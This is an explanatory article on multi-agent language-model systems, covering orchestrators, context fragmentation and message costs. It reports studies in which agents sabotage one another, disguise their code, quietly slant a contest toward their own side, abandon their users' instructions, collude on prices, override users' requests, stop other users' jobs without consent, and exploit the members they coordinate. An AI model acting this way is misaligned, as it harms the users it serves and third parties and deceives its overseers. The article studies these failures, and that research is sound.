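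The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the runs by whether they ended by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or in a truce (all three agreed on a way to end the conflict). Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often removed their hostile code, apologized for it in notes to the others, and asked for a human to step in.

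The 98 per cent figure describes how the runs ended and does not measure how peaceful they were. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later undid the lockout. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve such conflicts does not simply rise with other capabilities, since stronger models can also take forceful action faster.

In the two-division model, each manager has a separate decision to make, but here three agents had administrator rights over one backend, so all three held the same decision right. Giving only an orchestrator access to the machine would probably have prevented the sabotage, though Anthropic did not test this. The orchestrator would still have needed to know which language to choose.

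In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents themselves proposed a performance contest between the languages and agreed to accept the result. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

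The contest ended the fight with results everyone could check, an advantage over mere assertions. But the Rust agent could still slant the outcome through its choice of test. A user might also have wanted TypeScript because the company's staff know how to maintain it, which a speed test can't measure. The users' instructions didn't authorize any agent to let a contest decide the whole request. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both these contests and the runs in which agents stopped and asked a human, but only asking a human returns the decision to the people who gave the conflicting instructions.

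### Sellers that stop competing

Agents with opposed goals can also cooperate at the expense of people outside their agreement. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. All had the same wholesale price of 10, and each had to maximize its own profit. Undercutting would push the price down to about 10 in a single round, but over many rounds sellers can earn more by keeping prices high together. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

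Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. This evidence is weaker, because competing sellers of one product would also end up at the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far above 10 the matched prices were. Still, it suggests that forbidding subagents to message each other may not prevent collusion if they can read one another's work, since shared files can carry the same signals as a public board.

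Copies of a model do not always cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated version with communication, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. The time horizon in the prompt may also matter. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), isolated agents told to maximize their payoff for the current round and ignore later ones converged to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

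### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Most people who send an agent to a shared calendar or codebase want their own request handled, but the requests compete for something scarce. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 such scenarios in four settings and ran up to five models in each. Researchers shared a compute budget too small for all their jobs. Programmers needed their changes tested and merged before a release, but there wasn't enough testing capacity for all of them. Urgent patients called a fully booked clinic. Groups arranged a joint food order, reservation or trip.

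In every setting, the researchers compared a team with one agent per user against a single agent serving all users. The table gives results for two Claude models, Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Value of completed jobs, relative to the optimum | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
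| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, relative to the best plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams. Without the message channel, the compute-budget teams fell to 7 and 2 per cent of the optimum. In the clinic, however, teams did at least as well without messages as with them for every model except one, probably because shared patient notes gave them enough information.

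Differing objectives explain only part of these gaps. In the compute-budget setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, at least one agent had all those facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. The agents were too reluctant to displace a routine appointment. Three added instructions, including a rule against passing urgent patients on to alternatives such as a waiting list, raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent reached 84.3 per cent, but it worked without those instructions.

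Some agents did act against their peers. In 65 to 77 per cent of the group-order episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode the specific request. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues do not establish that either behaviour lowered success. In the compute-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Within the same scenario, episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it. For the group to do well, less valuable jobs had to free up compute for more valuable ones, and nobody had the authority to cancel them.

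### A shared representative and a lead

The single agent in this comparison represents all the users and reads their requests directly in one context, so no subagent can slant, delay or forget a report. An orchestrator above the users' agents, by contrast, learns only what those agents pass on. The results in the table therefore support using one agent for all users when their requests fit in one context and they accept the arrangement. They are only indirect evidence for putting an orchestrator above separate agents.

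Paliskara and colleagues tested that second arrangement too. They added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams in the compute-budget setting and told it to create the most value by the end. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Both versions beat the team without a lead at every group size. With an added instruction to rank jobs by value, they also beat the shared representative in groups of four and eight users, but not sixteen. Since advice alone helped, part of the benefit came from simply having a lead set priorities.

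In the merge queue, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams both reached 97 per cent of the best plan when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead began by dropping the last change on the list. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone, and Sonnet 5 agents did about as well with the priorities and an instruction to drop the last change. Most of the improvement came from the shared priorities, much as the two-division model implies for agents whose designer can set their objective.

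Appointing a lead made little difference to the group orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes so that only a lead could check out, 47.4 per cent of the Opus 5 reruns honoured the request, against 45.5 per cent of unchanged reruns. In the original episodes, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context at checkout only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate of the Opus 5 reruns to 73.1 per cent. An orchestrator with full authority can still place the wrong order if it acts before reading what the users want.

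### Centres with interests of their own

The leads in those experiments had no stake in the outcome, but *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies coordinators that do. In its model, agents may hand control to one of their number, the centre, and share a fixed cost κ among the m members of the group. Each delegate loses ℓ per round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile if κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ, which requires a group of at least κ/(κ − ℓ) members.

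The centre can take an amount d per round from a delegate, who is locked in for L rounds and then leaves with probability α. A departure raises the centre's own share of the fixed cost from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/[m(m − 1)]. If β is the probability that play continues after each round, and nobody replaces the delegate, the centre has no reason to exploit a delegate as long as

αβᴸ × κ/[m(m − 1)] ≥ d(1 − βᴸ)

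The left side falls quickly as the group grows. With κ = 1, the centre loses about 0.083 per round when one member leaves a group of four, but only about 0.005 when one leaves a group of fourteen. Belonging to a large group therefore takes little from each member, but large groups are easy to exploit. With the values the researchers chose (κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, β = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1), a group needs at least three members to be worth joining and at most seven for the threat of departure to restrain its centre, so thirty agents would need at least five centres.

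Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents. Half began with one centre over everyone and half with independent agents. Every simulation at some point had several groups within the predicted range, and this was the case in 117 of the 200 periods across all ten. But no stable arrangement emerged. Groups grew beyond seven, their centres exploited members, the members left, and new groups formed. In the simulations that began with one centre, centres took 104.4 per cent of the total gains from cost sharing, which left the delegates as a whole worse off than if they had stayed alone. In those that began with independent agents, centres took 91.9 per cent.

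Exploited delegates had to leave, but the threat of departure proved weak because centres could attract others or win the same ones back later. The researchers also gave 1,988 of Luna's decisions about exploitation to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly mentioned replacement members, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs after a departure.

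The prompts offered exploitation as a move with a known payoff, so these rates do not predict how often the orchestrator of a coding project would cheat its subagents. The experiment does show what can happen when a coordinator gains at its members' expense.

### Who instructs the orchestrator

An orchestrator settles a conflict when someone with authority over all the agents has a clear preference that the agents haven't been given. The shop owner wants an order screen that works, and the server and client subagents conflict only because their prompts are narrow. An orchestrator that knows the owner's goal can overrule either one without wronging anybody. The release manager's ranking settled the merge queue conflict in the same way, although the programmer ranked last still lost.

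No such ranking exists for the three languages. If the orchestrator takes its instructions from the user who wants Rust, it is in effect the Rust agent with more power. If it takes them from all three users, it has the conflicting instructions in one context before any work begins, so it can ask the users to decide instead of discovering the conflict through sabotage. But the users have given it no basis for making the choice itself, so their dispute becomes about what the orchestrator's prompt should contain.

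Instructions from above can also change how an orchestrator treats its subagents without the change being visible in its messages. In the trading firm of Zhang and colleagues, only the founder received instructions about competitive pressure. When those instructions attached consequences to the traders' rank, the manager divided the capital less evenly: the average gap between the traders rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0. Only 0.3 per cent of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away. Much of the effect came from one of the five pressure levels, and without that level the evidence is weak. Even so, users should check an orchestrator's allocations as well as its messages to see whose interests it serves.

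Users can also agree in advance on a rule for the orchestrator to apply. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that matching rules under which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences worked even better with language-model agents than with people. Rules that can be manipulated are riskier with such agents, because they may find strategies that people would miss. However, rules that nobody can manipulate are hard to find when a group must make one choice among three or more options. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may rank the options in any order and every option can win, the only such rule that doesn't use lotteries or payments is to let one fixed person decide. The choice between three languages for one backend meets these conditions. A company can name the person who decides, but users from different companies have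 no common superior to do so.

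## What is lost when each subagent sees only part of the task

Subagents with the same goal can still produce parts that do not fit together. Each one reads only part of the relevant material, fills the gaps with assumptions, and reports only some of them. This problem, called context fragmentation, can occur without any bias, because even an honest subagent will leave out a fact if it cannot tell that the fact matters to anyone else.

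### How a fact goes missing

Suppose the orchestrator in the shop example has already settled on pages of 100 orders. Its context also includes a long conversation in which the owner said that cancelled orders should stay visible because customers phone to ask about them. The orchestrator has to compress all this into two assignments. It asks the server subagent for a service that returns a customer's orders in pages and the client subagent for a screen that lists them, without telling either one about cancelled orders.

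Each subagent then makes choices that its assignment leaves open. The server subagent leaves out cancelled orders, and sends prices as whole numbers of pence because the database stores them that way. The client subagent assumes that prices arrive in pounds. It tests the screen on made-up sample orders priced in pounds, and the tests pass.

The subagents' reports again leave out detail. "Order service complete, all tests pass" is true, and so is the report about the screen. But when the orchestrator joins the two halves, a customer who spent £12.50 sees an order for £1,250, because the unit of price was never in the orchestrator's context. Cancelled orders are missing too, although the instruction to include them was in its context from the start.

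Software tools often fail to catch such mismatches. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that renames a field in an interface while another writes code for the old name. The two changes merge without a conflict, but the combined code is broken. To avoid such mismatches, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* advises developers to divide work by the context it needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code looks as it does.

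### What a summary can and cannot do

The strongest theoretical argument for keeping everything in one context is the data processing inequality. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in its context, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. Then

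I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a summary cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarizes. The proof is short. Whoever holds C could write the summary M and then decide exactly as a reader of M would, so the best decision based on C is at least as good as the best decision based on M.

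The inequality applies to the best possible reader, but a language model may use a short context better than a long one. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for the argument to hold in practice: both systems get the same total budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. The argument also has little bearing on tasks that need separate contexts or tools running in parallel.

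Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same cap on thinking tokens, using four models from three families. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent correct and the best multi-agent design, a debate, averaged 38.8 per cent. At 10,000 tokens the gap nearly closed: the single agent averaged 42.6 per cent and a team with assigned roles 42.3 per cent. The multi-agent designs did better at 100 tokens, but the models hardly reasoned under that cap.

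Although the caps were equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much thinking text in the step-by-step team as on its own, so the comparison if anything favoured the team. With that model, the single agent was right and the team wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

When budgets are unequal, a team may score better than a single agent because it used more computation. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building web applications, using two models at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons.

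Tran and Kiela also tested damaged contexts. When they masked or replaced 30 per cent of the words, the single agent still did better than the team, but at 70 per cent the team did better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic never put the team ahead. This suggests that corrupted information hurts a single agent more than extra information does, at least in contexts this short.

### Where a fresh context starts to pay

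Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their model, the chance that a step fails, ε, rises with the number of tokens in the context, c. Handing the work to a fresh agent shortens the context, but each handoff risks losing information.

The paper's running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. The chance of an error at each step, ε, rises with the number of tokens in context, c, according to −log(1 − ε) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. The paper assumes that each handoff adds 0.02, roughly a 2 per cent risk of error. A single agent then has a 57 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without an error, compared with 71 per cent for a chain of agents that each do five steps. At 100 steps, the single agent almost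 never succeeds, and the chain succeeds 16 per cent of the time. Handing over after every step is too often, because such a chain does better than the single agent only from 22 steps on.

Anchan and Sen chose those figures for illustration, but they also ran a real ledger task, measuring how fast one model's accuracy fell as its context filled and how much accuracy it lost at a handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that five-step agents would start to win at a depth of 10 steps. The five-step agents did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. The experiment confirms that they win on long tasks, but it had no runs shorter than 20 steps, so it didn't test whether they start to win at 10. It also covers only one model and one task.

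A single agent can get much the same benefit by compressing its own history, with the same risk of losing information. Anthropic describes a version of this for long software projects: the developer clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a structured note of the current state and next steps. Long tasks may therefore require handoffs even when only one agent works at a time.

### Decisive facts held by different agents

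Social psychologists have studied fragmented information in groups of people since the 1980s. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are spread among the members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments, which found that groups talked much more about what they all knew than about what only one member knew. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the facts.

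Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 episodes. A majority voted for the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100 per cent. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, random voting would produce one for the right option 31 per cent of the time, so most of the range from 17 to 36 per cent is no better than chance.

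The near-perfect solo scores show that the models could reason well enough from the facts, but the groups failed to bring the facts together or act on them. Anthropic notes the similarity to people, who often do not volunteer what only they know, or do not insist on it once the others agree. Mythos 5 did much better than the rest, which suggests that better models may reduce the problem, but it still chose wrongly in about one episode in seven. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also reports consistent failures and offers a benchmark of 65 such tasks, some taken from the experiments on people.

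Anthropic did not test an orchestrator here. An orchestrator that asked each agent for a recommendation would probably get four votes for the wrong option. To avoid this, it would have to ask each agent for its facts, including those that seem to count against the obvious choice.

### Two requests for one codebase

Coding tests show the same loss in work similar to the shop example. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark of more than 600 tasks, found that when two agents each added one feature, their success rate was on average 30 per cent lower than when one agent added both.

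*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) varied what the agents could see. The study used 155 pairs of requests, each pair for the same codebase. In complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must share an interface, as a server and client do. In pairs the paper calls contradictory, both requests change the same code. One user might ask for sorting that ignores capitalization and another for sorting in descending order. A single piece of code can satisfy both requests, but simply merging two separate solutions does not work.

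The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs. The second figure is an average over six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, which attempted all 155.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: Opus 4.8 / open-weight | Complementary: Opus 4.8 / open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 / 60 | 86 / 72 |
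| An orchestrator with both requests and a subagent for each | 58 / 46 | 77 / 59 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 / 60 | 77 / 71 |
| Two agents at once, each also shown the other's request | 56 / 48 | 83 / 71 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 / 24 | 63 / 66 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 / 19 | 57 / 53 |

Single agents mostly failed because they wrote code that did not do what the tests required, while parallel agents mostly failed when their work was combined. In 53 per cent of the parallel agents' failures on complementary pairs, the two halves merged cleanly but did not match on a name, a function's inputs or outputs, or the shape of the data.

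Sending messages helped only a little. Mediratta and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agents usually discussed the right topics, but often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then failed to carry it out. Copying the other request into each agent's prompt helped far more with the contradictory pairs. However, this version also told each agent to work with its partner to solve both problems, so some of the gain may come from agents doing the whole job themselves.

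The orchestrator's results isolate the effect of delegating, because it had both requests in full but had to pass them on and was not allowed to write code. It was less successful than the single agent in all seven combinations of model and coding tool, for both kinds of pair. With the open-weight models, the orchestrated runs also used fewer tokens than the single agent, so they may have done worse partly because they did less work. That explanation does not fit Opus 4.8, whose orchestrated runs used more tokens and still did slightly worse.

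### Why an orchestrator does not repair a thin report

The shop's orchestrator could easily have told both subagents to use pence, but neither had reported which unit it was using, and nothing in the orchestrator's context suggested that it should ask.

The two-division model can be adapted to show what this costs. Set λ = 1/2, so that nobody has any reason to exaggerate, but assume that every message leaves out a share S of what the sender knows, because it is short or omits something that seemed trivial. The formulas for expected losses then become

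L_C = A_C + S(1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

L_D = A_C + 4Sδ²/[(1 + 2δ)(1 + 4δ)]

At δ = 1, missing information adds 0.60S to the loss under centralization but only 0.27S under decentralization, and decentralization has the smaller loss at every finite δ. A manager knows one division at first hand and needs messages only about the other, while a coordinator needs messages about both. The coordinator would do better at δ = 1 only if the reports it receives left out less than 44 per cent of what messages between peers leave out.

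In Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, orchestrated agents did much better on the contradictory pairs than peers that exchanged messages. The orchestrator had read both requests itself, so it did not depend on reports for the most important facts. An orchestrator is useful when the conflict is visible in what it was given at the start, but less so when subagents discover the important facts as they work, as the server subagent did with the timeout. Leaving local details to the subagents also reduces the loss, since the orchestrator then needs reports only about the interface.

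### What different remedies restore

Developers have several ways to get missing information to the agent that needs it.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | The reasons and files behind an assignment | Space in the reader's context | Points the reader overlooks or misreads |
| Structured handoffs | Whatever the form asks for | Some writing at each handoff | Choices that the form does not cover |
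| Shared memory | Who is doing what, and recorded decisions | Upkeep and regular reading | Entries that agents fail to write or read in time |
| Questions to the orchestrator | The particular fact a subagent lacks | Waiting for an answer | Gaps the subagent does not notice |
| Working in turn | The other agent's finished code | Time, as the agents no longer work in parallel | The reasons behind the code |

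*Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes "forked" subagents that start with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. A forked client subagent would have the information about the cancelled orders and would not have to reread files that the orchestrator had already opened. But its copy would not include the server subagent's later choice of pence. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues from a single incident that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. If that is right, copying everything also gives up much of the reason for using a subagent.

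Giving agents more history can even do harm. In a study by Mediratta and colleagues, agents took turns editing code. Showing them the record of earlier edits doubled the share of handoffs in which one agent overwrote the other's work, from 15 to 30 per cent. Agents that saw the record often judged the earlier edits against their own request, took them for failed attempts and replaced them. Without the record, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it.

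A line for "units and formats" in a structured handoff would have prevented the error in the shop's prices. It would not catch a different mismatch, such as one over time zones, unless somebody had thought to ask about that too. If the interface is known in advance, the orchestrator can write it down in full before either subagent starts.

Shared memory works well for keeping track of tasks. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested a store in which coding agents record the state of each task and take out temporary claims on it. The share of completed work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 0.78 to 0.00. Claims alone were not enough, because agents still rediscovered what others had found. This test measured duplicated work, which is easier to prevent than two agents making different assumptions about a price. Mediratta and colleagues' agents could exchange messages through a shared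 file but still failed on most contradictory pairs.

Some tools also let a subagent stop and ask. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes subagents that pause for clarification or approval. A subagent that detects an ambiguity, such as whether to include cancelled orders, can resolve it with one question. But the client subagent detected no ambiguity in the price format, so it would not have asked.

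Having agents work in turn is the remedy with the best evidence. For Opus 4.8, a single handoff raised success on contradictory pairs from 16 to 54 per cent, using about as many tokens as two agents that worked at once without contact. The second agent reads the code itself rather than a report about it. For example, a client subagent that started after the server was finished could request an order and see a price of 1250. Mediratta and colleagues reject this approach for large organizations, where each agent might have to wait for a hundred others. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* proposes planning the schedule before work starts as a compromise. Warnings about conflicts often arrive too late, because agents can write the conflicting code within seconds.

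### Folding subagents back into one agent

In October 2026 Anthropic advised its business customers to reconsider many of their subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that companies often give each team its own subagent, so the system mirrors the organization chart. In several comparisons at customer companies, a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions it loads only when needed, frequently outperformed both a team of subagents and one enormous prompt. It was also often cheaper and faster. One company's dozen specialist subagents had made it hard to give customers a consistent experience.

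Anthropic would keep subagents in three cases: when a full context measurably worsens a single agent's work, when parallel tasks benefit from fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The first two cases fit Anchan and Sen's model, in which the benefit of a fresh context has to exceed what the handoff loses. The cases that justify subagents will change as models do. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, which go out of date as models improve.

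KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade-press article on this advice, says Anthropic recommends that developers first build about ten test cases for the whole job, because otherwise each team may improve its own part while nobody measures the overall result. Developers should then merge, one at a time, the subagents that wait for one another's output or work on the same data, and run each test case more than once. In one example, a support agent became faster after the merger but started answering questions about delivery dates itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist. KIberblick also notes that the advice serves as advertising for Anthropic's own migration tools and that the customers are unnamed.

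A partial view can be an advantage for a reviewer. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving a fresh subagent selected evidence and a specific question, without the history of how the main agent built the code. The reviewer then has no earlier reasoning to defend. In the shop example, a reviewer could place a test order for £12.50 and look at the screen without knowing either subagent's assumptions. Anthropic recommends such verifiers because they need little context to check a result, as long as their instructions require the full set of tests.

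## The price and delay of communication

Even when agents share one goal and report everything that matters, each message between them uses computation and takes time. An orchestrator reduces the number of messages in all but the smallest teams, but it acts on reports that may already be out of date.

### Counting messages

In each round, an orchestrator sends an assignment to each of its n subagents and receives a report from each, so r rounds take 2rn messages. If n peers each write to every other peer once per round, d rounds take dn(n − 1) messages. The orchestrated system therefore needs fewer messages when n is greater than 1 + 2r/d. If both systems run the same number of rounds, they need equal numbers of messages when n is three. When n is two, the peers need two messages per round and the orchestrated system needs four. When n is ten, the peers need 90 and the orchestrated system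 needs 20.

Kim and colleagues count rn exchanges for an orchestrator and dn for peers, so both counts grow linearly with n. The peer count is this low because they count a message once, however many agents receive it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) instead counts each time one agent reads another's message, which gives n(n − 1) reads per round among peers. With a leader that consults at most k peers per round, there are at most 2k reads, however large the team. This saving depends on the cap as well as the leader, since a leader that consulted everyone would require 2n reads.

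In practice, teams of agents leave many channels almost unused. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged 1,902 runs of coding agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a four-part specification was divided among the agents, teams of two, four and eight sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. The number of possible sender–receiver pairs grew faster, from 2 to 12 to 56, so messages per pair fell from about three to 1.27. Most of the growth in messages came from agents contacting one another for the first time. In the eight-agent runs, the agents without a part of the specification sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

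On a longer task with sixteen steps, teams of eight and sixteen sent almost the same number of messages per run, 47.0 and 46.8. Destefanis and Aste conclude that in the largest teams, adding agents no longer adds messages. But the teams of sixteen relied more on broadcasts. Messages to one named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. If every agent read every broadcast, the number of times a message was read rose from about 121 to 522. Messages became shorter as teams grew, so the total amount of text read rose less sharply.

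Naming one agent the coordinator in its prompt did not concentrate message traffic on that agent. A designer probably also has to close the channels between subagents to get the lower message count of an orchestrated system.

### What each agent has to read

If every message has m tokens, the agents in an orchestrated system read a total of 2nm tokens of new messages per round, and those in a peer-to-peer system read n(n − 1)m. The orchestrator alone reads nm, slightly more than the (n − 1)m that each peer reads. The most that any one agent reads is therefore about the same in both systems, but in the peer-to-peer system every agent reads that much. In both, the context window limits how many messages an agent can take in.

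Messages also stay in the context, and the model processes the whole context at every call. Suppose five peers exchange 500-token messages for four rounds, with one model call per agent per round. Each round adds 10,000 tokens to the agents' contexts, or 40,000 in total. But each call also includes the messages from all earlier rounds, so the models process 10,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 100,000 tokens of messages. With an orchestrator and five subagents, the messages add 20,000 tokens to the contexts, and the models process 50,000.

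Model providers still charge for text that a model has processed recently, but at a lower rate. According to Anthropic's cost guide for Claude Code, a message to an idle session sends that session's full context to the model again, so a one-line question can use many tokens. Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams reprocessed about 10.5 million tokens of earlier context per run on the shared specification.

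Removing links between agents doesn't always reduce the number of tokens that models read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the tokens that pass along links from the tokens in the prompts that models read. One of the five efficiency methods they tested removed several links from a team of six agents that solved school mathematics problems, but added a final agent that read every agent's output. Prompt tokens rose from about 11,900 to 14,700 per problem, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

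Shared files can replace repeated messages, because an agent writes a file once and any number of others can read it. When Destefanis and Aste required eight-agent teams to coordinate through files, the agents wrote about 42 per cent fewer tokens on the shared specification, and the reprocessed context fell to 6.6 million tokens. On a task where each agent handled steps in a chain, the same rule raised written tokens by about 10 per cent, because those agents already passed their work along in files and the rule only added more files.

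### Measured token use

Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents load the same material into several contexts, send messages to coordinate, and summarize their results at handoffs. In one of its experiments, subagents assigned to plan, implement, test and review used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. According to its cost guide, agent teams in Claude Code use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the members plan before they edit, and token use is roughly proportional to team size. Kim and colleagues measured overheads of 58 to 515 per cent, depending on the architecture.

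The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 used about 15 times as many tokens as a standard chat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. This larger figure is compatible with the range of 3 to 10, because a chat usually involves far less work than an agent's task. With Claude Opus 4 as its orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as its subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test.

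This early result came from models that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and a multi-agent system may improve less on today's single agents. The Decoder also names token use as a key factor in the system's performance, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation rather than from the orchestrator. Research suits such a system unusually well, because subagents can search different sources without consulting one another much. The server and client subagents in the shop example must agree on an interface, so they would use more of their tokens to coordinate.

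### How long the agents wait

Because agents can work in parallel, running time increases proportionally less than token use. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports a system that made 1.70 times as many model calls as a single agent, cost 2.02 times as much, and took 1.31 times as long. Anthropic likewise finds that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent, and recommends parallel work mainly for its thoroughness.

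Rounds of communication must run one after another because each depends on the messages from the one before. Passing a fact through an orchestrator also takes two messages instead of one, and the orchestrator needs time to read and rewrite the fact in between.

An orchestrator can reduce these delays by planning further ahead. In *SyncPlan*, You, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared language-model coordinators in Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare dishes together. An earlier coordinator, which called its model repeatedly during play, completed 91.3 per cent of tasks in one standard kitchen but 71.5 per cent when conditions there changed. SyncPlan writes a sequence of actions for every cook in one call, including when one cook must wait for another. A small detector triggers a new plan only when events invalidate the old one. Even before the researchers trained its model for the game,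 SyncPlan completed 92.2 per cent of tasks in the standard kitchen and 88.4 per cent in the changing one. It took 11 seconds in the changing kitchen, compared with 53 minutes for the earlier coordinator. In another changing kitchen, both coordinators did well and their success rates differed little.

### A fresh local view or an old global one

In *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, Moeller and Krishnamachari derive how old a complete view can be before a current view of one part becomes more useful. They begin with two sensors that measure independent signals, X and Y, each with mean zero and variance σ². The task is to estimate the current average, (X + Y)/2. An agent that sees only the current X estimates X/2 and misses Y/2, so its expected squared error is σ²/4.

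An agent that sees both readings from τ seconds ago knows the old average exactly, but both signals have changed since. The coherence time T describes how long conditions stay predictable: the best prediction of a signal is its old value multiplied by e^(−τ/T). The average has a variance of σ²/2, and the old readings leave a share 1 − e^(−2τ/T) of it unexplained. The single fresh reading is therefore better when

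σ²/4 < (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), or τ > (T/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35T

With a coherence time of ten seconds, one current reading is more useful than two readings that are four seconds old.

The same reasoning covers many agents whose decisions affect one another. Let η be the share of the avoidable loss that remains when each agent sees only its own current conditions, where the avoidable loss is what the agents would suffer with no information at all. A complete view of age τ leaves a share 1 − e^(−2τ/T), so fresh local information is better once

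τ > (T/2) ln(1/(1 − η))

In the sensor example, η is 1/2. The proof splits the best current decisions into a part predictable from the old conditions and a part due to changes since then. Old information cannot help with those changes, however much of the system it covers.

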